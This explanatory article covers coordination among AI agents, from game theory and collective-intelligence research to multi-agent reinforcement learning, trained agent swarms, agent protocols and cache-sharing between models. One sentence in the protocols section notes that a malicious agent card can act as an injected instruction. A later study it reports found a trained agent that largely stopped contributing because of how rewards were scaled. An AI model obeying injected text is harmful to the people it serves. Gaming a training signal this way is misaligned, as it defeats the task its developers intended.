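# Coordination among AI agents and collective intelligence beyond human capacities

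## What limits human coordination, and what would it take to exceed it?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps, observing and acting as it goes. Most recent agents combine a language model (a neural network that reads and writes text) with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers also run agents in groups, where one might write code while another tests it. Researchers study how such groups coordinate their work, and whether they could do it in ways that people cannot. Much of the relevant theory predates these agents and comes from game theory, management and the psychology of small groups.

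A model is a trained network, and an instance is one running copy of it, with its own memory of its task. A company can train a model once and then run thousands of instances, which start out the same and diverge as they build up memories of different tasks. Coordination means fitting actions together so that they work jointly, whether or not anyone's interests conflict, as when two people carry a sofa downstairs. Cooperation is narrower and means acting for joint benefit when each party could gain by not doing so. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, which can be higher or lower than that of its best member.

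### Conflicting interests and missing information

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a cooperation problem. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to cooperate, defecting gives A 5 instead of 3. If A expects B to defect, defecting gives A 1 instead of 0. A therefore does better by defecting either way. The same reasoning applies to B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Talking beforehand doesn't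 change this unless something makes promises binding, because a player who has promised to cooperate still faces the same payoffs.

In a common-interest game all players receive the same payoff, so nobody has a reason to cheat, but they can still miss the best outcome. Suppose two programmers each pick a file format. They earn 3 each if both pick the new one, 1 each if both pick the old one, and nothing if their choices differ. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, including the worse one, because a programmer who abandons the old format alone drops from 1 to 0. The programmers can fail to coordinate on the new format because neither knows what the other will do.

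Real groups usually face both problems at once. Colleagues want the project to succeed, but each would like someone else to do the dull parts. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive setting.

### Why larger groups lose efficiency

Larger groups are harder to coordinate even when their members have no conflict of interest. If every member may need to talk with every other, a group of n people needs n(n−1)/2 pairwise channels. When a group grows a hundredfold, from 10 people to 1,000, the number of channels grows 11,100-fold, from 45 to 499,500.

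Frederick Brooks applied this formula to software projects in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He criticized measuring jobs in "man-months", which treats people and months as interchangeable. They are interchangeable for picking cotton, where workers can divide the field and don't need to communicate. But extra workers don't speed up a job when one step has to wait for another, as in much debugging. Most software falls in between, because a team can divide the work but the parts interact. Each new member then needs a fixed amount of training and adds communication that grows with the size of the team, and this extra work can cancel the gain from dividing the job.

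Brooks's law states that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," though Brooks himself called this an outrageous oversimplification. One of his examples shows the mechanism. Three people have four months for a job estimated at twelve person-months, but the first month's work takes them two. If only that first part was underestimated, nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them. The training uses three person-months that nobody had budgeted, while the other two original members finish only two person-months of work. Five people then have one month to do seven person-months of work, plus the effort of redividing the job five ways. The project is about as late as if nobody had joined.

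The evidence supports a milder version. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) measured output per member in eight ways across 201 open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. Doubling a team's size was associated with a 22 to 30% drop in average output per member, controlling for how many colleagues' code each member edited and what share of their editing was of other people's code. Total output therefore still rises by 40 to 56% per doubling. If that relation held over the whole range, a team that grew from 2 to 1,024 members would have 512 times as many people but only 21 to 55 times the output.

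There are reasons to treat these figures with caution. Gote and colleagues counted everyone who contributed code in a 42-week window as a team member, so a popular project with hundreds of one-off contributors will appear to have low output per member regardless of how much effort coordination takes. Other researchers, using similar data, have found output growing faster than team size. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes one such result, in which the advantage began to shrink beyond ten members. Team size alone also explained less than 15% of the variation in output per member, and adding the two measures of who edits whose code raised that to nearly half. Members who spent more of their time changing code that others had written produced less, which fits the idea that the main difficulty is learning what somebody else knows.

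A strict hierarchy of 1,000 people needs only 999 reporting lines, far fewer than the 499,500 channels it would take to connect every pair. Saving on bargaining and communication is one of the classic explanations of why firms exist. But news from the bottom of a hierarchy passes through several summaries on its way to other parts of the organisation, and each summary leaves something out.

Of these obstacles, training looks the easiest for software agents to avoid, since a copied instance can start with the original's memory of the project. Copying doesn't help with tasks whose steps must happen in order. It also doesn't eliminate the pairwise channels, though each one may require less effort to use.

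### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

Brooks's argument is about output per person. Psychologists have instead asked whether some groups, like some individuals, are better at thinking than others across different tasks.

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours on a set of tasks. These included thinking of uses for a brick, solving visual puzzles, reasoning about a moral problem, planning a shopping trip and typing a difficult text, according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a later paper in the same line of research. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. Factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities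 behind a set of correlations, produced one factor, which Woolley and colleagues called c. It accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, about as much as the general factor does in individual intelligence tests.

Each group then played checkers against a computer. The group's result had a correlation of 0.52 with c and 0.18 with its members' average intelligence, the latter too weak to distinguish from chance. The second study, which had 152 groups and used an architectural design problem instead of checkers, had similar results. The groups with high c had members who were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and they shared speaking turns more evenly. They also had more women, which the emotion-reading scores largely explained.

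This result became famous but disputed. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. They suspected that groups that made little effort had inflated the correlations. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this.

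*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) collected 19 samples. Woolley and affiliated researchers had reproduced the collective intelligence factor, c, in every attempt, while every independent attempt had partly or wholly failed. Across the eight samples that included a separate test of performance, c correlated with that test at 0.26, half the figure from the checkers game. Most of the studies were too small to detect the effects they were testing for. This also weakens the original claim about individual intelligence, because a study of 40 groups would usually miss a real but modest correlation.

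The largest analysis in favour is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which covered 22 studies, 5,279 people and 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, best predicted by how members worked together. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reported that this was about twice as important as individual skill. Woolley also co-wrote the 2021 analysis, so it doesn't settle whether the result replicates independently. The proposed structure has since changed. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) found that three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, fitted data also from 22 studies and 1,356 groups better than the plausible alternatives. The evidence for specific ingredients looks shaky too, because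 *High-performing teams*, a later independent study, found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, emotion-reading or the share of women.

A single c factor is still unproven, but whether or not it exists, there is a lot of room for organisation to affect group performance. Earlier meta-analyses cited by Rowe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between members' average intelligence and group performance, which means average intelligence accounts for about 8% of the variation in performance. Some of the rest is measurement noise. These experiments offer little guidance on very large collectives. The groups in Rowe and colleagues' review had two to six members, and c only ranks groups against one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them beat its best member working alone.

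### Collective superintelligence

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any present cognitive system across many very general domains. Present systems include today's companies and research communities as well as individual people. A corporation can do many things that no employee could do alone, but AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* describes corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence that fall short of Bostrom's definition. Bostrom's earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* also excluded them, because they are worse than a single brain at many things. The scientific community, for example, can't hold a real-time conversation with anyone.

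Bostrom's book describes two other forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with the example of looking up a fact online. A person working ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one would. The guide concludes that a fast mind could do anything a comparable collective could, except perhaps where a group benefits from its members' varied knowledge and approaches. Even this exception is doubtful, according to the guide, because one fast system could try varied approaches in turn.

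People have long disagreed about how much the extra minds are worth. A commenter on the guide counted significant advances per scientist and found that they fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, which the commenter blamed on the scientific community's inability to absorb most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One argued that if organisation were the whole problem, cutting science back to its size in the 1700s should barely slow progress, which is hard to believe. The two explanations lead to different expectations for AI, because better coordination would relieve a shortage of attention but would not make the remaining problems easier.

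### Four yardsticks for "beyond human"

A group of agents could coordinate better than humans in one respect and much worse in another, so it helps to consider four measures separately.

Size is the easiest measure of coordination to count and the least informative. Human organisations can already have a million members or more, even though the anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated that one person can maintain only around 150 stable relationships. A very large group whose members work together as closely as a team of five would be new.

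Speed is how quickly the whole group can take in news, decide and act. Human institutions tend to be slower than the people in them. A shop assistant reacts to a theft within seconds, while the company may need months to change its theft policy.

A group's tightness depends on how fully its members share what they know and how far they can rely on one another's promises. *machine learning futures 6* (2016) contrasts machines, which exchange gigabits per second, with humans, who manage only bits per second and so accumulate conclusions they never get to pass on. The gigabit figure is an upper limit on what machines can share, because the receiver still has to make sense of what arrives. In a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, members of a perfectly tight group would never end up with 1 each, because they could rely on one another's promises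 to cooperate.

The last measure is whether a group of agents achieves results that no human group has matched. Most people care about this measure, but it is easy to misread because a single very capable model might achieve the same result alone. Crediting the result to coordination requires comparing the group with a single agent that uses the same amount of computing.

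## How do agents learn to act together?

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a score called a reward for the results, and shifts towards whatever scored well. It ends up with a policy, a rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed so far. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way in the same environment. The simplest version is a common-interest setting, where all the agents share one reward. Even then, they observe different things, and each has to learn while its partners' behaviour is changing.

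### One goal, separate views

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, each agent receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of the environment's state. Each agent then chooses an action based on its own history of observations. The combined actions set the probabilities of the next state and the reward that all the agents share. Solving the problem means finding the set of policies, one per agent, that maximises the expected total reward. A planner may work out all the policies together beforehand, but once the agents start, each can use only its own observations.

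Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning a limited number of steps for several agents, each seeing only part of the state, is much harder than planning for one. If a single agent can see the full state, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent sees only part of the state, exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more agents, the problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, and solving it exactly probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

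Suppose an agent receives one of two signals before each of five moves, and has two actions to choose from. It can face 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 different histories, so it has 2^62 possible policies, or about 4.6 quintillion. A pair of such agents has about 2 × 10^37 combinations. A single agent doesn't have to search all its policies, because it can condense its history into a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and act on that. But if two agents, A and B, have different histories, they have no belief in common. A's best move depends on what B will do, which depends on what B has seen, and A can only guess at that. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the added difficulty of having two agents to this lack of a common belief.

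The proof by Bernstein and colleagues turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. The environment picks two positions on a huge grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position without knowing the other agent's position. The pair loses a point if the tiles break a rule, for example if both agents have the same position but name different tiles. They can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same valid tiling of the entire grid, and deciding whether such a tiling exists is known to be NEXP-complete.

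If agents shared every observation, the team would act as a single agent. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication left the worst-case difficulty unchanged in every class of problem they studied. The two results are compatible because messages in their model carry a penalty, and the agents must also work out when sending one is worthwhile. They also found easier special cases, including some solvable in polynomial time. In practice, researchers give up the guarantee of finding the best plan and try to learn a good one.

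### Moving targets and shared rewards

Many learning methods estimate a Q-value, which is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action in a certain situation. The simplest way to train a team is to let each agent learn its own Q-values and treat the others as part of the environment. But the others are learning too, so an action that used to work may fail once a partner changes its behaviour, which is called the moving-target problem. A single Q-learner is sure to reach the right values if it explores enough, but Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) point out in *QMIX* that independent learners have no such guarantee, even with unlimited exploration. They also call independent learning a surprisingly strong benchmark in practice.

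Treating the whole team as one learner means that agents no longer have to adapt to teammates who are also learning, but it creates too many options. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. The learner would also need everyone's observations at every step, which the agents may not be able to share when they act.

The other difficulty is credit assignment. A shared reward measures how well the team did but not how much each agent contributed. If five agents win a match, training on that reward reinforces everything they did, including a blunder that nearly lost the match. Rashid and colleagues describe one remedy, an earlier method called COMA, which estimates how the team would have done if one agent had acted differently and the others had acted the same.

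Developers usually train agents in a simulator, which gives the training algorithm access to the full state and every agent's observations. This allows centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the algorithm uses all of this information during training, but each agent's policy uses only that agent's own observations.

### How QMIX divides up a team's value

QMIX is a well-known method of this type. Each agent has a network that estimates Q-values for its own actions from its own history. A second network, the mixer, combines the values of the agents' chosen actions into one team value, Q_tot. Training adjusts all the networks together to make Q_tot a better prediction of the team's reward, and the corrections that flow back through the mixer tell each agent's network how much its action mattered. The mixer's weights depend on the full state, but they can never be negative.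 As a result, the team value never falls when any one agent's value rises:

∂Q_tot / ∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a.

This rule lets the agents choose separately. Suppose A's values are 2 for left and 5 for right, and B's are 1 for stay and 4 for go. Neither A's switch from left to right nor B's switch from stay to go can lower the team value, whatever the other agent does. Right and go are therefore the best pair, or tied for best, and each agent can find its part of the pair by picking the action it values most. Ten agents with ten actions each compare 100 values instead of ten billion. The team no longer needs the mixer once training ends.

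An older method added up the agents' values. Rashid and colleagues show its weakness with a small game, in which the first agent begins by choosing between two rounds. In one round, every combination of actions pays 7. In the other, the pair gets 0 if both play A, 1 if only one plays B and 8 if both play B. The best plan is for the first agent to choose the second round and for both agents to play B. But when values are added, an agent's switch from A to B must add the same amount whatever its partner does. In this game, the first switch adds 1 and the second adds 7. The older method valued the best outcome at only about 6.5, so the first agent chose the round that pays 7. QMIX can represent all four payoffs, because the reward never falls when an agent switches to B.

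QMIX also has trouble when an agent's best action depends on what another agent is doing at the same moment. In the programmers' choice of file format, matching on the new format paid 3, matching on the old one paid 1, and not matching paid nothing. Switching to the new format helps if the partner has switched and hurts if the partner hasn't, so QMIX can't fit all four payoffs. If all four outcomes are equally common in training, the closest fit gives 3 to the best match and 1/3 to everything else. That is good enough to find the best match here, but *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that some problems don't allow an accurate approximation.

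Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX on small battles in the video game StarCraft II, with one agent controlling each unit. QMIX did better than both independent learning and the summing method, and had a considerable advantage on a task that mixed unit types.

### Teammates and strangers

Self-play trains an agent against or alongside copies of itself. OpenAI used it to train OpenAI Five, a team of five copies of one network, to play the video game Dota 2. In April 2019 the team beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. OpenAI handled credit assignment with a setting called "team spirit", which ranged from 0, where each copy received the reward for its own character's achievements, to 1, where it received the team's average. OpenAI raised the setting during training. Dota 2 teammates share what they can see,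 so the five copies had nearly identical observations, and the result is limited evidence that self-play can coordinate agents with separate views. The match against OG also allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

OpenAI Five's members had trained together. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied partners that hadn't. In their lever game, two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9, but the players score only if both pull the same one. Self-play settles on an arbitrary 1-point lever, because 1 is the highest possible score. Two agents trained independently this way match only one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, but self-play never picks it.

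Hu and colleagues' alternative, other-play, shuffles the labels of interchangeable options separately for each agent during training. If an agent favours "lever 4", its partner's lever 4 could be any of the nine interchangeable levers, so the habit earns 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is not interchangeable with any other, so its label stays fixed. Agents trained this way therefore learn to pull it, and they score 0.9 with a stranger as well as in training. The method needs a list of the game's symmetries, and both developers must have agreed to use it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) showed that it can fail even then, because two incompatible strategies can tie for the best other-play score.

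The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Hu and colleagues' self-play agents scored about 24 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but about 2.5 with agents from separate runs of the same training program. Other-play raised the score with separately trained partners to about 15, and to about 22 when the agents also practised predicting the status of their own hidden cards. In a preliminary test, agents trained with other-play also did better with human partners.

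Meta built Cicero (2022) to work with people in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make alliances and often break them. Agents trained purely by self-play had developed strategies that didn't fit with how people play, so Meta's researchers kept Cicero's planning close to moves that humans would make. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than once. Diplomacy is a mixed-motive setting, so the players don't share a reward. Some researchers have tried adding contracts to learning in such settings, so that agents can promise each other part of their rewards.

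A written description gives the options names, which might make language models less prone to the lever problem. People can use such cues, for instance to guess where to meet a friend they have lost in New York. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language-model agents on nine small games. In one of them, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. The light would let Bob guess correctly every time if they had agreed on a code, but they haven't, so the best choice is to remove the wall and take a certain 5 points.

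In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that there was "no inherent reason" to prefer one code over the other and decided that "on" would usually mean cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was dog. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games, even when each played with another instance of itself. The models did worse when they were told that their partner was an identical instance. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. In the remaining games, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't tell from the light which animal it was.

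These models are no longer the strongest, but newer ones gave mixed results. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had. A short instruction, shared by both agents, to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. But it also made agents too cautious in games where they could have developed a code as they played.

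### Training teams of language models

A typical language-model team has an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and combines their results. Developers can write the rules for this by hand. Anthropic did so for its Claude Research tool, with prompts that set the sub-agents' roles and how many to start, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). Epoch AI expected training to make such prompts unnecessary, as it had already done for telling models to "think step by step". AI companies have growing amounts of computing power to spend on teaching coordination, and an orchestrator that has seen the task is better placed to choose the number of sub-agents than a developer who has to decide in advance. Epoch AI thought major announcements could come within a year or two.

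One came within six months, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that learned when to start sub-agents and what tasks to give them. According to Kimi, it could use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps at launch, and the company's *Agent Swarm* page gives limits of 300 and 4,000 for a later version. Moonshot trained only this orchestrator and kept the sub-agents frozen. A wrong final answer doesn't mean that every sub-agent erred, and freezing them avoided having to work out which ones did, a problem known as credit assignment.

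The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, scores the final result, and the other two prevent specific failures. An orchestrator tends to do all the work itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse, so r_parallel rewards it for starting sub-agents. That reward could lead it to start many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so only the final result counted by the end. It also limited the number of steps on the slowest path. If three sub-agents take 4, 5 and 20 steps in parallel, the round counts as 20 steps, so a fourth sub-agent is worth starting only if it takes over some of the longest job.

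On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single Kimi K2.5 agent 60.6%. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many facts at once, the scores were 79.0% and 72.7%, and the swarm reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. But a single agent that cleared its history whenever it ran out of room scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, so most of the swarm's advantage there may come from keeping each agent's working memory short. These comparisons also don't separate the effect of training the orchestrator from the effect of having sub-agents. Running many agents at once doesn't guarantee a matching gain in speed, either. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents busy at once but didn't save more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

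Frozen sub-agents can't adapt to their orchestrator. Training everyone together, as *WideSeek-R1* (2026) did with a lead agent and up to ten sub-agents at a time, brings back the problem of credit assignment. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on BrowseComp by applying three kinds of reinforcement learning to a model that had already learned from worked examples. In the paper's own method, a separate language model with access to the correct answer judges each sub-agent's report. Training then doesn't penalise sub-agents whose reports were helpful when the team does worse than usual on a question, or reward those whose reports were misleading when it does better than usual.

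| Training | Accuracy | Misleading reports | Steps on the slowest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 72.5% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Then orchestrator only | 70.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Then whole team, shared credit | 71.0% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Then whole team, credit per report | 73.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Two of the three methods left the team less accurate than before, but the differences are small. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so a score near 72% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and chance could account for much of the ranking. The 39% cut in steps is more impressive. The drop in misleading reports is weaker evidence because training had optimised against the same kind of judgement.

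Wu and colleagues' model benefited from sub-agents only after training. Before training, it scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% with sub-agents. Afterwards, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with them. Most of that improvement came from the worked examples, since reinforcement learning added only about a point of accuracy. Three larger models gained 6 to 9 points from sub-agents in the same set-up without this training, though their developers may already have taught them to delegate.

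Training can also make agents worse at working together. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs in which one agent planned the solution to a maths problem and the other carried it out. To measure an agent's influence, they hid one of its messages and checked how much the next message changed. Both agents had influence before training, but afterwards the second mostly left blanks or repeated what the planner had written. The pair's score on 500 problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of only three problems, but training should have raised it.

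Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training formula, which divided each attempt's learning signal by the number of turns so that long conversations wouldn't dominate. Each turn of a successful two-turn conversation therefore received twice the weight of a turn in an equally successful four-turn one. This favoured short conversations, and the quickest way to shorten a conversation is for one partner to stop contributing. Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem. The pair reached 78.4% once Zhang and colleagues also rewarded messages for their influence and trained the second agent to discard bad work and start again. Credit assignment within groups "remains poorly understood", according to *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), and these fixes are still specific to particular set-ups.

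The evidence so far supports Epoch AI's prediction that developers would start to train agents to coordinate, and gives some support to the idea that training works better than hand-written rules. Epoch AI also named two limits of agent teams. Teams are expensive to run, with Claude Research using 3.75 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as a single agent. They offer large gains only on tasks that split into parts with little shared context. Epoch AI believed that most economically relevant tasks split this way, but called the true share an open problem.

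Its forecast was mainly about agents from a single provider and was much less certain for agents from different companies with competing interests. The lever game suggests that coordination between companies' agents could be difficult even without competing interests, because a company that trains its agents only with one another may give them habits that work well inside the team and fail with anyone else's agents.

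## How much can agents tell one another?

Agents that haven't trained together can still send each other messages, and in late 2026 those messages are nearly always text. Text works between any two language models, and people can read it. It is also slow, because the sender writes one token at a time and the receiver then has to process the message. Some researchers have therefore built systems in which one model passes its internal numbers directly to another.

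### Message standards

Two standards cover most of agents' communication with tools and with one another. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an agent use tools and data sources, such as a company's database. Agent2Agent, which Google published in 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. IBM merged its competing protocol into Agent2Agent. Since August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, has managed both standards.

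*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how the current version of Agent2Agent works. If a planning agent needs a driving route from another company's agent, for example, it first fetches that agent's card, a small file that the company publishes at a fixed address on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, where to send requests and how to log in. The planner then sends a message made of parts, each of which is text, raw data, a link or structured data. The other agent can answer at once or open a task, which has an ID and a status such as "working", "completed" or "input required". The finished route comes back as a separate object called an artifact. For longer jobs, the planner can check the status periodically, keep a connection open, or leave an address for updates.

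These protocols standardise the format of messages, but the receiving model still has to interpret the text. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents collaborate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Companies can therefore keep their methods private and use any model they like, but the planner sees only the other agent's replies and the status of the task. The Model Context Protocol also moved towards looser connections in 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a server now handles each request independently, so operators can spread requests over many machines without synchronising them.

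Ghumare lists several things that Agent2Agent leaves out. The protocol has no standard directory, so an agent can read the card of a site it already knows but needs a separate catalogue to find new ones. Cards describe skills with names, tags and examples, so a model has to guess whether "route planning" includes routes for lorries. Payment needs a separate protocol. Trust is a bigger problem. A company can sign its card to prove that nobody has altered it, but the signature doesn't show that the company is trustworthy. The card's text also goes into the reading agent's context, where a malicious description can act as an instruction.

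### How much fits in a token

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits, since 2^17 is 131,072. Just before picking a token, the model has a vector, a list of numbers that sums up its computation so far. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,900 tokens. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a similar comparison to argue that picking a token discards most of what the model has worked out, including the alternatives it considered and how likely each one was.

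But 65,536 bits is only the vector's maximum capacity. Suppose the model has just read a 200-token question, which held at most 200 × 17 = 3,400 bits. The model computed the vector from the question by a fixed procedure, so the vector can't hold more than 3,400 bits of information about the question. A second copy of the model that reads the same question will compute the same vector, so sending it the vector saves some computation but adds no information. A different model might gain more, because the vector may reflect things the sender learned in training that the receiver did not.

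A sender can also state its uncertainty. "Probably Tuesday, possibly Wednesday" takes only a few more tokens than "Tuesday". How useful a message is depends on how much information the receiver lacks, how much of that information it can use, and how long the message takes to arrive.

### Fusing two models' caches

Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and revise that vector in a series of layers. Each layer also computes keys and values for the token. Roughly, a key describes what information the token carries, and a value holds that information. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys and draws most on the values whose keys match best. It stores the keys and values in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache serves as the model's working memory of what it has read and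 written.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network, called a fuser, to add information from one model's cache to another's. The two models, a sharer and a receiver, read the same question and build their own caches. They may split the text into tokens differently, so the method matches each of the receiver's tokens with the sharer's token that covers most of the same characters. It also pairs up the layers, starting with the last layer of each model and working backwards. The receiver's cache in layer n then becomes

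Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₘ)

where Cₙ is the receiver's original cache, Sₘ is the sharer's cache in the matching layer m, and Fₙ is the fuser, which works out a correction from both. A learned switch turns off the correction in layers where it doesn't help. The receiver writes its answer from the corrected cache, and the sharer writes nothing. Training leaves both models unchanged and adjusts only the fuser, using 500,000 examples of good responses.

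For comparison, Fu and colleagues had the sharer write an analysis of each question for the receiver to read. The receiver in their main tests was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). These are its average scores on four multiple-choice tests:

| Sharer | Receiver alone | With text | With fused cache | Speed-up over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
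| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.0% | 42.6% | 48.0% | 3.5× |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 37.0% | 42.4% | 46.6% | 1.5× |
| Qwen3-4B Base | 37.0% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 14.4× |

On one of the tests, the first sharer's message averaged 80 tokens and took 1.3 of the 1.6 seconds the pair spent on a question. Fusing the caches instead took 0.09 seconds and cut the total to 0.45 seconds. The 14-fold speed-up in the last row is mostly due to an unsuitable sharer, which often failed to follow its instructions and wrote far too much.

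Cache fusion's accuracy lead over text is weak evidence that caches convey more than words do. When Fu and colleagues used a second copy of Qwen3-0.6B as the sharer, the average still rose from 37.0% to 46.4%, and replacing the copy with Qwen2.5-0.5B added only 1.5 points. The copy contained no information that the receiver lacked, so most of the gain must come from the extra training and computation in the fuser. The text set-up had no such training, and reading a message from a different model gave lower accuracy than fusing with a copy. This problem doesn't affect the time savings.

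### Does the receiver use what it gets?

Copies of one model don't need a fuser, because their caches already have the same format. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built teams of copies with roles such as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each agent feeds its latest vector back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps, and passes its whole cache to the next agent. Only the last agent produces text. In tests with Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, these teams were about four times as fast as teams whose agents wrote to each other, and produced 71 to 84% fewer tokens.

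The headline accuracy gain of 14.6% compares teams that shared caches with a single model. Compared with teams that exchanged text, the average gain was 2.8% when the agents worked in sequence and 4.6% when specialists reported to a summariser. On medical exam questions, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 53.0% alone, 75.0% in a text team and 75.3% in a team that shared caches.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether the last agent in such a team was using the contents of the cache by swapping it for one the team had built while working on a different question. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on school maths problems was 93.7% either way, and on the medical questions it fell only from 75.2% to 74.8%. Blanking out the cache lowered accuracy on the medical questions by 14.7 points, so the last agent did benefit from having a cache, but it hardly mattered which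 question the cache was about.

The result was different when the receiver needed the information. Cheng and colleagues showed the sender four made-up facts of the form "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver, which hadn't seen them, had to say which of four names went with a given word. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the right cache and 23 to 25% of them with an irrelevant one, which is about chance. With a cache from another set of facts, it gave the answer that matched that set about 64% of the time. So the cache can carry information between agents, but standard tests give every agent the full question, which leaves little to pass on.

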